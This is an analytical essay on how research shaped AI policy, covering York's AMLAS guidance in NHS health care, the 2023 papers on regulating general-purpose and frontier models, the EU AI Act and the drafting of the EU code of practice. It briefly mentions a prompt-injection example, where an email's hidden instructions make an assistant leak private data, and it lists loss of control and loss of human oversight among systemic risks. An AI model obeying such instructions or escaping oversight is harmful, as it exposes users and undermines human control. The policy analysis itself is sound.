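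Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS suited health care but needed a supplement. This conclusion deserves some caution because the researchers chose the two companies, and employees of both helped write the review. Ibrahim Habli, who co-wrote AMLAS, was also a co-author of the review, and the York programme paid for the work. Some of the questions also invited agreement, such as one asking whether the AMLAS approach to verification was sensible. The review's criticisms are more credible because they went against the interests of several people who made them. The review is decent evidence that manufacturers could understand AMLAS and fit it to their existing work, but it did not test whether AMLAS makes a tool safer.

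### The supplement and its intended readers

Laher originally planned to extend AMLAS for "adopters", such as clinicians, according to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Supporting technology adopters to assure the safety of the autonomous systems*. But NHS Digital's published *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, addresses manufacturers and tells them to read it after familiarising themselves with AMLAS. It mentions hospitals mainly as partners with whom the manufacturer should agree responsibilities. The University of York reports that a later phase of SAFR developed "deployment patterns" to help adopting organisations.

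The supplement is easy to trace to the workshops. It has the same five themes that ended the review, in the same order: whole-system safety, the role of clinicians, the limits of performance measures, data, and the division of responsibilities once a tool is in use. Under the first, NHS Digital lists six techniques for finding hazards. Under the second, it identifies six points in AMLAS where a clinician should contribute, including when the team checks the data and when it tests the finished tool in practice.

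It also addresses where to deal with "data drift", a question the review had left open. Data drift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. If a hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the new images are slightly sharper, the screening tool may become less accurate even though nobody has changed it. NHS Digital tells manufacturers to write a safety requirement for drift in stage 2 and to show in stage 6 that they have met it. For example, they could require the tool to flag unfamiliar images, and agree with the hospital who watches for those warnings and who can switch the tool off.

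In their review, Laher and colleagues also asked for extra stages for monitoring and modifying a tool after deployment, but the supplement only tells manufacturers to consider these matters within stage 6.

The supplement reaches the third of the five degrees of effect, because an official body incorporated York's method into its own guidance. But it is a weaker example of academics persuading officials than it looks. Laher had been a master's student at York, where he worked with Habli, and he was affiliated with both York and NHS Digital when he wrote the review. Somebody at NHS Digital therefore already knew AMLAS's authors and their methods before AMLAS arrived there. This supports the Canadian finding that personal links get research read, but it is hard to say how AMLAS would have fared without them.

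### A standard that auditors can check

A company can follow AMLAS and still have nothing simple to show a hospital that wants to buy its product. British Standard 30440 addresses that problem. BSI's *Auditable guidance launches for AI in hospitals* (2023) announced the standard's publication on 1 August 2023. BSI's *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023) explains that the standard contains clauses an auditor can check, and that a product that passes can receive a certificate. Hospitals can then require the certificate from their suppliers.

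The standard originated partly outside York. BSI's *Champion safety and ethics* traces it to work at Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, which a panel from industry, government and health care then built on. Before publishing a draft, the panel consulted academics and suppliers and asked a group of patients what they wanted from the standard, according to Future Care Capital. Lloyd's Register Foundation says that York's experts contributed to the draft and that new standards refer to the programme's guidance.

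A reference of that kind counts as citation, the second degree. It gives readers a reason to look at AMLAS, but a supplier does not have to follow a document just because a standard mentions it. Whether an auditor looks for AMLAS depends on the wording of each clause. York's experts could have had a larger effect by contributing to the draft, but only a comparison of successive drafts would show which clauses they changed.

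The same people and organisations recur here too. BSI and Human Factors Everywhere were both partners in SAFR. Mark Sujan of Human Factors Everywhere was the lead author of *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023), the published overview of the standard. His co-authors on it included staff of the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the Wellcome Trust. By 2025 Sujan was publishing as a York researcher. Because of this overlap, the fact that an idea is shared is little evidence of who had it first.

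### What has legal or practical force in 2026

AMLAS is not binding. Hawkins and colleagues describe it as "guidance only" and disclaim liability for losses. They use "shall" for the required elements, but these are required only of people who want to claim they followed the method. The NHS supplement gives the advice official standing but does not make it mandatory. BS 30440 is voluntary unless a buyer requires it, in which case a supplier that ignores it may lose a contract.

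The stronger requirements come from two NHS clinical safety standards. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy it. Both require a clinical safety case, so a manufacturer might use AMLAS to write the part about machine learning. But the versions of both standards that Laher and colleagues cite date from 2018, three years before AMLAS, so York's guidance cannot have led to the requirement.

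These NHS clinical risk management standards were still in use in 2026. A July copy of the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Adopters guidance* has a chapter on complying with them. According to slides by Cheung, a clinical informatics specialist, officials have been reviewing the standards, partly to keep pace with new technology. AMLAS would gain force most directly if a revised DCB0129 required evidence on training data or model verification. Such a revision could also be used for text tracing, because some of York's terms, such as its four tests for data, are distinctive enough to recognise when they appear together.

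The link with the medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, is weaker. The programme's guidance includes an entry on identifying applicable rules, which the University of York credits to the MHRA and NHS Digital. The regulator was therefore willing to explain its rules through York's programme, but this is a smaller step than using AMLAS to decide whether a device may go on sale.

The MHRA's own rules are also changing. The British Orthopaedic Association's *Reference Materials and NICE* describes a national commission on AI in health care, chaired by the clinician Alastair Denniston, that is meant to guide the regulator. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's summary of the commission's two reports from 2026, respondents saw the existing framework as a foundation for safety that falls short for AI systems that continue to evolve. AMLAS has a similar weakness, because it is designed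 mainly for models that finish learning before anyone uses them. Paterson and colleagues also say they are concerned with traditional machine learning rather than large language models. The AI scribes covered in Cheung's slides write up consultation notes and generally rely on language models. York's guidance therefore fits a system that reads mammograms much better than newer tools like these, which general practices are adopting.

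### Would NHS Digital have got there anyway?

In December 2022 the programme published a review of its own impact. Lloyd's Register Foundation says independent evaluators carried out the research, which included 13 in-depth case studies, interviews with team members, a survey of the programme's community and visits to workshops. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *AAIP Impact Report 2022* (2022) describes it as a project "we undertook" to understand and document the programme's impact. Both descriptions can be true, because a programme can hire outsiders to do the research and publish the result itself. But the programme then has an interest in what readers conclude, and setting out to document impact assumes there was some.

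Laher says on the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's website that, without York, NHS Digital might have developed a process like AMLAS from the existing literature, but that it lacked the dedicated staff to do so as quickly. He also credits York with explaining how to do the work as well as what was needed.

Laher was answering the question behind the fifth degree, and the effect he described was largely one of timing, which can still matter a good deal. Suppose 30 new machine-learning tools enter hospitals each year and the programme leads a regulator to adopt a better method of assessment two years earlier than it otherwise would. Sixty more tools then get the better assessment. From the third year, the regulator would have used the method anyway, so the programme makes no further difference to the method, however often people cite its work.

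Laher's concession is fairly credible, because people who want to flatter a programme don't usually volunteer that they might have managed without it. He could still have underestimated how much his colleagues learned from York, or overestimated how quickly they would have learned it elsewhere. The Centre also chose to publish his answer, and he had close ties to York.

The programme's review contains statistics as well as case studies. Counts of downloads or of regulators engaged are weaker evidence than a considered answer like Laher's. Somebody may download a document and never open it, and a regulator may attend a workshop and change nothing, so these counts do not establish even the first degree. The case studies are better evidence because they can show that a named organisation used the guidance for a particular task, but the choice of cases is a problem. If 13 organisations found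 the guidance useful, a reader also needs to know how many others tried it and gave up, and those who gave up are less likely to belong to the programme's community or answer its survey.

In a later, more critical paper, *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, York researchers Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025) examined 22 of the demonstrators. They found that only one, on AI in the Welsh ambulance service, had used a method for understanding the wider setting in which people would work with the technology. AMLAS depends on that understanding, since its first stage assumes that somebody has already worked out how the whole system could cause harm. Habli co-wrote both AMLAS and this paper, which makes the criticism more credible than praise from him would be.

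A better test of AMLAS would compare safety cases written with and without it. Researchers could give the same medical tool to several engineering teams, assign half at random to use AMLAS, and ask assessors who don't know which teams used it to count the hazards each team missed. This would show whether regulators who adopt the method sooner are likely to make patients safer, though not whether York changed any regulator's mind.

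## Two unsolicited papers of 2023 on regulating the most capable models

Officials helped write the ICO's guidance and the NHS supplement to AMLAS. Two papers from 2023 on general-purpose models had no official partner, and no government had asked for them. In April, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) argued that the EU's AI Act should cover these models. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed rules for the most capable models. Its co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

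The EU later regulated general-purpose models, and much of the July paper's safety advice reappears in a UK government document from that October. But in both cases others were already pressing for similar measures, so it is hard to say how much either paper changed.

### Five requests to the EU

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal's main requirements applied to "high-risk" AI, which it defined by use. Suppose a large company trains a language model without a specific use in mind, and a small firm turns it into software that sorts job applications. Sorting applications is a high-risk use, so the small firm would have had to meet those requirements. The large company would have had almost no duties, although only it knew what data the model had learned from.

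The 2022 version from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, instead gave the original developers some duties and left the Commission to work out the details. But it exempted developers who "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in their instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. The large company could therefore have passed its duties to the small firm by adding one sentence to its manual.

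The April brief answered both texts. The people who led it came mainly from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and Yale. The Mozilla Foundation counts 57 other signatories, including academics at Princeton, Oxford and Cambridge and campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch. It also lists Irene Solaiman, then policy director at Hugging Face, among the leaders. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models, so this brief had a company co-author too, although the AI Now Institute's announcement does not name her.

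The authors made five requests, each with a page or so of argument:

1. Define general-purpose AI broadly, as the Council had, so that the law covers speech recognition and statistical models as well as chatbots.
2. Recognise that some risks come from the model itself. For example, a model may produce hate speech or reveal phone numbers from its training data, and a firm that builds an application on it cannot fully prevent this.
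3. Regulate the whole product cycle, and hold the original developers accountable for their data and design choices.
4. Do not let developers escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.
5. Do not endorse narrow tests that companies could treat as a box-ticking exercise, and consult civil society and researchers outside industry on how to evaluate models.

In Pielke's terms, the authors were open advocates. They did not draft clauses, which makes their influence harder to trace, because legislators could have adopted any of these ideas without copying the wording.

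### From an exemption to a chapter

The European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act in June 2023, two months after the brief. It placed duties directly on developers of "foundation models", which learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated the final text, which was adopted in 2024 and has a separate chapter on general-purpose models.

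| Request | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition | Main new duties for foundation models | Models with "significant generality" that can perform many distinct tasks | Narrowed |
| Recognise risks in the model itself | Developers must identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including risks to rights and democracy | Only developers of models with "systemic risk" must do this | Adopted for the most capable models |
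| Regulate the whole product cycle | Duties on data, design, testing and documentation | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content for most models | Adopted in a weaker form |
| No escape by disclaimer | No such escape for foundation models | No such escape from the model duties | Adopted for models |
| No narrow tests, wide consultation | Independent experts may help to evaluate models | Standardised evaluation for models with systemic risk; civil society may support the drafting of codes | Partly adopted |

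The first row matters because the authors wanted to cover fairly ordinary systems. The Council's definition explicitly included speech recognition, but a model that only transcribes speech probably lacks the "significant generality" that the final Act requires.

The Act may even conflict with the brief on evaluation. Gebru and colleagues warned that no stable "state of the art" existed for evaluating these models, but Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". A code of practice gives the details.

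The Act also distinguishes between models in a way that the brief did not recommend. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. Developers of models below the threshold have to document them but generally don't have to assess how dangerous the models are. Parliament's version had no such threshold and was closer to what the brief recommended.

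As Open Future pointed out, the brief did not separately discuss open-source models, which developers release for anyone to download and modify. The treatment of these models helped decide which companies had to comply with the Act. The final text exempts their developers from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies tried to weaken the Act with a wide open-source exemption and a higher computing threshold. Two of the experts interviewed for the paper mentioned the French company Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former senior French official, had lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

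Four of the five requests at least partly became binding law, which is the fourth degree of effect. But this does not show that legislators took them from the brief. The Council had added general-purpose AI to the text the year before, as Tech Policy Press' *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* noted, and the brief cited reports that Parliament was considering duties for developers. ChatGPT had also made the gap more obvious. NBC Washington's *Europe Should Make Its A.I. Regulations More Sweeping, Prominent Experts Urge* quoted Sarah Myers West, one of the brief's leaders, as saying that attention to generative AI had given the clause "greater visibility".

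The Mozilla Foundation also published a brief on the gap in the Commission's draft. ALLAI's *General Purpose AI & Foundation Models* opposed excluding general-purpose AI from the Act, while BSA, a software industry association, argued that including it would contradict the Act's main objective. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023) sent negotiators recommendations on definitions, outside assessments and a European AI office.

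The brief's fourth request is the most likely to have had an effect of its own, because it targeted a specific exemption that later disappeared. But anyone who read the Council's text could have spotted the same loophole. The brief may have helped mainly by showing legislators that more than 50 experts and organisations would support closing it.

### Twenty-four authors and a proposal for licences

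The July white paper was longer and covered a smaller group of models. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as the ability to help a non-expert make a biological weapon. They did not think existing models had reached that point. The April brief, by contrast, dealt mostly with harms that researchers had already documented.

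Of the 24 authors, seven listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. An eighth worked at Cohere For AI, another AI company's research lab, and a ninth contributed as an independent contractor for OpenAI. Three of the six lead authors were company staff. The other 15 authors came mostly from universities and from think tanks such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Three of them, Markus Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Jess Whittlestone, had also signed the April brief.

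According to a note on the paper, the 24 authors' contributions ranged from writing to giving feedback and taking part in a workshop, and they did not necessarily endorse every claim. Some may therefore have done little more than people consulted on a draft. Readers cannot tell which proposals the company staff wrote, supported or opposed.

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons to regulate frontier models before anyone puts them to a particular use:

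- **Unexpected capabilities.** Developers may not know what a model can do when they release it. Users have found, for instance, that asking a model to reason step by step can make it much better at solving problems.
- **Unreliable safeguards.** People find ways around them. An attacker might send an email with hidden instructions that cause an AI assistant to leak its user's private data.
- **Rapid spread.** In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers use its LLaMA model, and within a week other people had posted it online. No regulator could have recalled it.

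From this they concluded that governments needed safety standards, information about what developers were doing, and ways to make them comply. They suggested that regulators could require companies to report on their models, audit them and protect whistleblowers. The abstract also calls for registration, but the body of the paper gives little detail on how a register would work.

To enforce the standards, they considered letting a supervisory authority fine companies, or requiring a licence. To get a licence to release a frontier model widely, a company would have to show that it met the standards, much as a drug company has to test a drug before selling it. It might also need a licence to develop the model, because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release. For that licence, the regulator could ask for proof of good security and a risk assessment before training began.

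The authors considered licences justified only for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches seemed inadequate, and thought licensing existing systems could be excessive. They also warned that regulating too early could lock in bad rules.

They suggested a threshold of 10^26 training calculations, ten times the figure the EU later chose, as one possible way to decide which models to cover. A regulator can check that figure before training starts, but it becomes less useful as developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer calculations. The authors suggested lowering the threshold over time to compensate.

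### What the UK government kept and what it left out

On 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. The paper describes nine safety "processes" that frontier AI companies could adopt and says that readers should not take them as "government policy that must be enacted".

| Proposal in the July paper | UK text of October 2023 | Outcome |
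|---|---|---|
| Assess dangerous capabilities and controllability | Evaluate both, as well as societal harms and system security | Adopted and extended |
| Let outside experts test models, with enough access and time | Let independent evaluators test models before release, with enough time and access to versions without safeguards | Adopted in more detail |
| Set rules that link a model's risk to how a company may deploy it | Companies set risk thresholds in advance and commit to safeguards at each one | Changed, with companies setting the thresholds |
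| Reassess models after release, perhaps every three months, and be ready to withdraw them | Reassess at regular intervals and prepare for rapid withdrawal | Adopted without the three-month example |
| Predict a model's capabilities before training it | Test earlier or similar models first | Adopted |
| Report to regulators, by law if necessary | Share information with "relevant government authorities" | Made voluntary |
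| Register, fine or license developers | No such requirement | Dropped |

The UK text matches the July paper closely on technical practice but poorly on enforcement. Suppose a company's tests show that a new model could help someone design a dangerous virus, and that no safeguard reliably prevents it. Under the July paper's standards, the company should not deploy the model, and a licensing authority could refuse permission. Under the UK text, the company would ideally have set a threshold for this risk and prepared to pause. But if it set a lax threshold or ignored its own policy, the document gave officials no power to stop the release.

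Shared wording also supports a link. Both documents pair "dangerous capabilities" with "controllability", and both define the relevant harms as resulting from "intentional misuse or accident". These phrases are more distinctive than a general call for testing, but both groups of writers could have taken them from an earlier paper on evaluating models for danger, which Anderljung and colleagues cite.

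The UK government cites the July paper once, in a footnote to the statement that some training data may make a model more dangerous. The footnote is in the section on auditing training data, which the July paper did not propose as a standard. The citation shows that somebody involved in the drafting knew the paper, but gives little evidence of where the main proposals came from.

In the acknowledgements, the government thanks the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where several of the paper's authors worked, for contributions such as comments on drafts and suggested practices. It also thanks seven other organisations and four Oxford academics, and says it showed a draft to the companies that were about to publish safety policies. The paper's authors and their employers may therefore have influenced the text through conversations as much as through the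 paper.

Much of the content also had another source. The government says that companies had already committed to six of the nine processes in July 2023, the month the paper appeared. These included evaluating models, sharing information and securing models against theft. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose staff had co-written the paper, were among the companies that made these commitments to the White House. The practices in both documents could therefore have come from the companies. Anthropic had also published a policy of increasing its safeguards as its models became more capable, which is the idea behind the first of the UK's nine processes.

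The paper clearly reached the second degree of effect, citation in an official text, and probably the third, since some of its content seems to have entered the UK document. There is no good evidence for the fifth. Without the paper, officials would still have had the companies' commitments, Anthropic's policy and advice from the same researchers. The paper's detailed advice on outside evaluators is the part most likely to have made a difference, because it goes well beyond a general promise to allow testing.

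### What became of licences and registers

The idea of licensing predates the July paper. The paper quotes Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, calling for "a licensing regime", and refers to a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023. It also cites a January 2022 opinion poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance.

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US federal law requires companies to get a licence before they train or release a frontier model. The Act does let the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models and order them to withdraw a model. These powers resemble the supervisory authority described in the July paper.

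The proposal to register models has been somewhat more successful. Parliament's version of the AI Act would have made developers enter their foundation models in an EU database. The final Act dropped this, but Article 52 requires a company to tell the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after the company learns that it will. The Commission then publishes a list of these models. This gives regulators much of the information that a register would, though only about the largest models. Parliament voted for its database in June 2023, before the July paper appeared, so the idea cannot have come from the paper.

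In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained models with more than 10^26 calculations, describe how they protected the models, and share the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The order used the same threshold, 10^26, that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested three months earlier. This match is weak evidence of influence, about as weak as the shared 15-day deadline in the invented example. Anderljung and colleagues had chosen 10^26 partly because it was probably more than any developer had used so far, and they credited the estimate to others. Officials who wanted a round number above every existing model could easily have arrived at it on their own. The same number appeared in a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

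### Should company staff help to write the proposals?

Critics of writing with company staff worry that whoever writes the first proposal influences which questions legislators ask later, even if no one is dishonest. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, but the dominant technology companies that supply it "are not disinterested". *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites, as an example of regulatory capture, a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules on general-purpose AI narrowly. A proposal with academics' names on it may be more persuasive than a company's own white paper, so it matters more who wrote it.

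Licensing rules that look strict could benefit a large company by burdening its smaller rivals more. If compliance cost £20 million a year, a company that spends £2 billion a year would use 1 per cent of its budget, while a rival with £50 million would use 40 per cent. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that received licences. They suggested subsidies for smaller developers and action against abuses of market dominance.

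There are reasons to doubt this motive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because it could be captured, but notes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors. It presents pressure on a regulator from the many other interested groups, such as lawyers, media companies and the health care industry, as a greater concern. Fines, outside testing and a licence to develop models would have cost the co-authors' employers more than the voluntary system they had in 2023.

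The authors argued for involving companies because regulators need knowledge of frontier AI that private companies often have. Officials who don't understand how developers test a model, or how it behaves after release, may write rules that are useless or easy to evade, and these officials are easier for companies to capture. But the authors accepted that relying on experts from companies could bias rules towards industry. They recommended that governments hire their own experts, make officials wait before taking jobs in the industry, and seek detailed input from academics and civil society before adopting any of the proposals.

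This is a good argument for getting information from companies, but a weaker one for making their staff co-authors. Company researchers could explain how they test models in an interview or a signed comment, and outsiders could then decide what to recommend. Co-authors also have a say over what the paper leaves out, which readers can't see. If company staff co-write a proposal, it would help to state who wrote each part and where the authors disagreed. The July paper does some of this. For example, it says that some authors preferred to define frontier AI by how far it advances the state of the art, but it doesn't say which authors.

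### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues studied how companies try to influence US policy on general-purpose AI. They held 17 online interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the US, but three interviews were with people from EU organisations and one was with someone from a UK think tank. The researchers did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

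They defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways companies can exert influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Form of influence | Interviews in which experts considered it important, out of 17 |
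|---|---:|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Status, such as a reputation for technical expertise | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most also worried more about weak or absent rules than about strict rules that protect large companies. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. These answers count somewhat against the theory that the July paper's company authors supported licences to shut out rivals.

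The findings on agendas and academia are more relevant to the paper. Several experts worried that companies' voluntary policies would become the starting point for regulation, which is roughly what happened in the UK's October document. One interviewee said that companies can support researchers who already agree with them, "rather than paying them to change their view". If so, a co-authored paper could be sincere and still help a company, because the company can choose which researchers to work with.

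The counts measure what these experts found important, not how often companies succeeded. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly through referrals and convenience, and the table of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. Excluding company staff made it easier for interviewees to speak freely about the industry, but it left out the people who knew most about what the companies were trying to achieve. The study is decent evidence that informed outsiders saw agenda-setting as the main channel. Wei and colleagues did not examine the July paper or test whether company co-authors change what a paper recommends.

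Three signatories of the April brief, Abeba Birhane, Roel Dobbe and Zeerak Talat, later co-wrote *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which uses news coverage of major AI events to map how companies influence regulation. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the team identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and compared the methods with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports can reveal more cases than 17 interviews, but journalists are more likely to cover a public fight over a bill than a disagreement between co-authors about a paragraph. To find out what company staff changed in a paper like *Frontier AI Regulation*, researchers would need its successive drafts and the co-authors' comments on them.

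## Independent experts draft the EU code for general-purpose AI

In 2024, the European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, many of them academics, to draft the code of practice that companies can use to comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. This gave some researchers a direct role in writing guidance, where a year earlier they had to hope that officials would read their papers. One of the experts was Markus Anderljung, who was first author on the July 2023 paper about frontier models.

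The experts published three drafts before the final text of July 2025 and often explained what they had changed. Outsiders can therefore see how the code changed in more detail than they can for the ICO's guidance or the UK government's paper on frontier AI.

### What a company gains by signing

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice for general-purpose models. The office may invite developers and national authorities to help draw them up, and civil society, industry, academics and independent experts may support the work. The article doesn't specify who should write the text, so the AI Office could have outsiders write it. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

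The finished code has three chapters. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the transparency and copyright chapters are for all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. The safety chapter sets out detailed procedures for duties that Article 55 states briefly, such as evaluating models and reducing systemic risks.

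The code is voluntary, but ALLAI calls it the default and straightforward way to demonstrate compliance. Suppose an official asks two companies, only one of which signed the code, how they assessed whether their models could help hackers. The company that signed can show its records for each of the code's procedures. The other has to explain its own method, which may be just as good, and persuade the official that it is adequate.

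In all three drafts, the experts wrote that following the code would not be "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the AI Act. But Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Thirteen drafters and nearly 1,000 participants

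On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited organisations to take part. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included model developers, companies that build products on those models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics.

The participants divided into four working groups on transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risks, technical ways to reduce them, and governance inside companies. Five chairs and eight vice-chairs led the groups and wrote the drafts. Nine of the 13 worked on safety, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The experts wrote that the AI Office had selected them partly for their independence, "including absence of financial interests". They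 differed in this respect from several co-authors of the July 2023 paper.

The other participants were consulted but were not authors. They could speak in working-group meetings, put questions to the chairs, answer polls and send written comments. The chairs also met national representatives and members of the European Parliament. The AI Office ran the process and gave the experts organisational support and legal advice, as they acknowledged in their second draft.

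| Text | Published | What the drafters had to consider | Time for written comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 427 submissions to an earlier consultation | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 354 submissions on the first draft | 27 days, over Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 336 submissions on the second draft | 19 days |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Comments on the third draft | None |

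The drafters had three weeks between the deadline for comments on the first draft and the publication of the second. To read all 354 submissions, they would have had to get through about 17 a day while also holding meetings and rewriting the text. They admitted in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they might not have got round to some of the passages they left unchanged. In text tracing, an unchanged passage therefore does not show that the experts considered it and decided to keep it.

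The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) scheduled the third draft for the week of 17 February, but it appeared about three weeks later. The final code was due by 2 May and came almost ten weeks late, 23 days before the duties it explained took effect.

Member states and the European Commission, not the experts, had the power to approve the code. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) announced that they would assess whether it was adequate, and on 1 August 2025 they concluded that it was. Officials had chosen the experts, run the consultation and judged the result, but the experts had written the text, at least formally.

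### Outside tests before release

The July 2023 paper had proposed that outside experts test frontier models. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but not to use outside testers. The code's drafters therefore had to decide how much outside testing to ask for.

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) proposed that companies ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deploying a model. The AI Office or other suitable evaluators could do the testing. The drafters did not define "sufficient", and they asked readers who should count as a suitable evaluator and when outside testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive.

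The experts wrote in the second draft that some respondents wanted stricter requirements, while others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. Developers argued that few organisations could do the work yet, that it could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might lead to companies needing permission to release a model.

The drafters responded by limiting the requirement to particular risks. A company would need outside assessors for a risk if it could not show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise to assess the risk itself. For example, a company whose new model was much better than its rivals at finding software flaws, but no better at biology, would need outsiders to assess the risk of cyber attacks. It could assess the biological risk itself if it employed good biologists.

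They also tried to address the fear that companies would need permission to release their models. Companies would not have to send the assessors' findings to the AI Office until they released the model, and could disagree with the findings as long as they recorded the disagreement. A company that looked for a qualified assessor in good faith and found none could rely on its own staff and explain why.

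Other respondents got more detail on what a proper assessment involved. Assessors would need expertise in the relevant risk, good information security and enough independence from the company. The company would have to give them enough access, time and resources, and let them report their results independently. Industry critics thought this went far beyond existing practice, in which developers gave a few selected assessors access under strict conditions. They wanted the code to give more credit for work that outsiders do after a release, for example when companies pay people to find flaws.

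The third draft again required companies to obtain an outside assessment before releasing a model, unless they could show that the model was safe enough not to need one. The think tank interface (2025) described mandatory assessment as still "fiercely contested" at that point. The think tank supported strict requirements, arguing that outside assessors would protect citizens' rights and keep companies honest about their safety processes.

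Appendix 3.5 of the final safety chapter requires companies to have independent external evaluators test their models. An encyclopaedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, summarises the two exemptions. The first covers a company that can show its model is "similarly safe" to one whose compliance with the code is already established. The second covers a company that cannot find a suitably qualified evaluator. The company in the example could not use the first exemption for its model, which is skilled at hacking. The second could excuse many companies if qualified evaluators remain scarce.

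The experts narrowed the requirement in the second draft, then strengthened it in the third by making it the default. The final text concentrates on evaluating models, whereas the first draft also suggested that outsiders might review a company's evidence, safeguards and overall safety framework. An evaluator who measures how well a model can hack may therefore not be asked whether the company's decision to release it was reasonable.

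### Which risks count as systemic

The list of systemic risks matters because companies have to analyse every risk on it, whereas they have more discretion over risks that are not on it. It changed as follows, alongside the provision on outside assessment:

| Text | Risks that every signatory must treat as systemic | Outside assessment before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination | "Sufficient" independent testing |
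| Second draft | Much the same, except that automated AI research is part of "loss of human oversight" | Required for certain risks |
| Third draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Required unless the model is safe enough |
| Final code | The same four | Required, with two exemptions |

The first change mostly reclassified automated AI research, in which models do the work of improving AI. Such research could make progress faster and less predictable. In the second draft, the experts moved it into the entry on human oversight as an example of a capability that might lead to a loss of control. They explained elsewhere in the draft that capabilities "are not risks in themselves".

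They also published the considerations they had used to compile the list. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. The experts added other considerations, such as whether harm would spread quickly, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether developers could assess it. They also considered whether major international reports recognised the risk, including the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio had chaired.

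Discrimination fits these considerations less well than cyber attacks do. A simple model that ranks job applicants can discriminate against thousands of women, so the risk is not obviously specific to the most advanced models. This may be why the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the risks that companies should merely consider in the third draft. The opening statement to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the changes only in general terms, as simplification, clarification and added detail.

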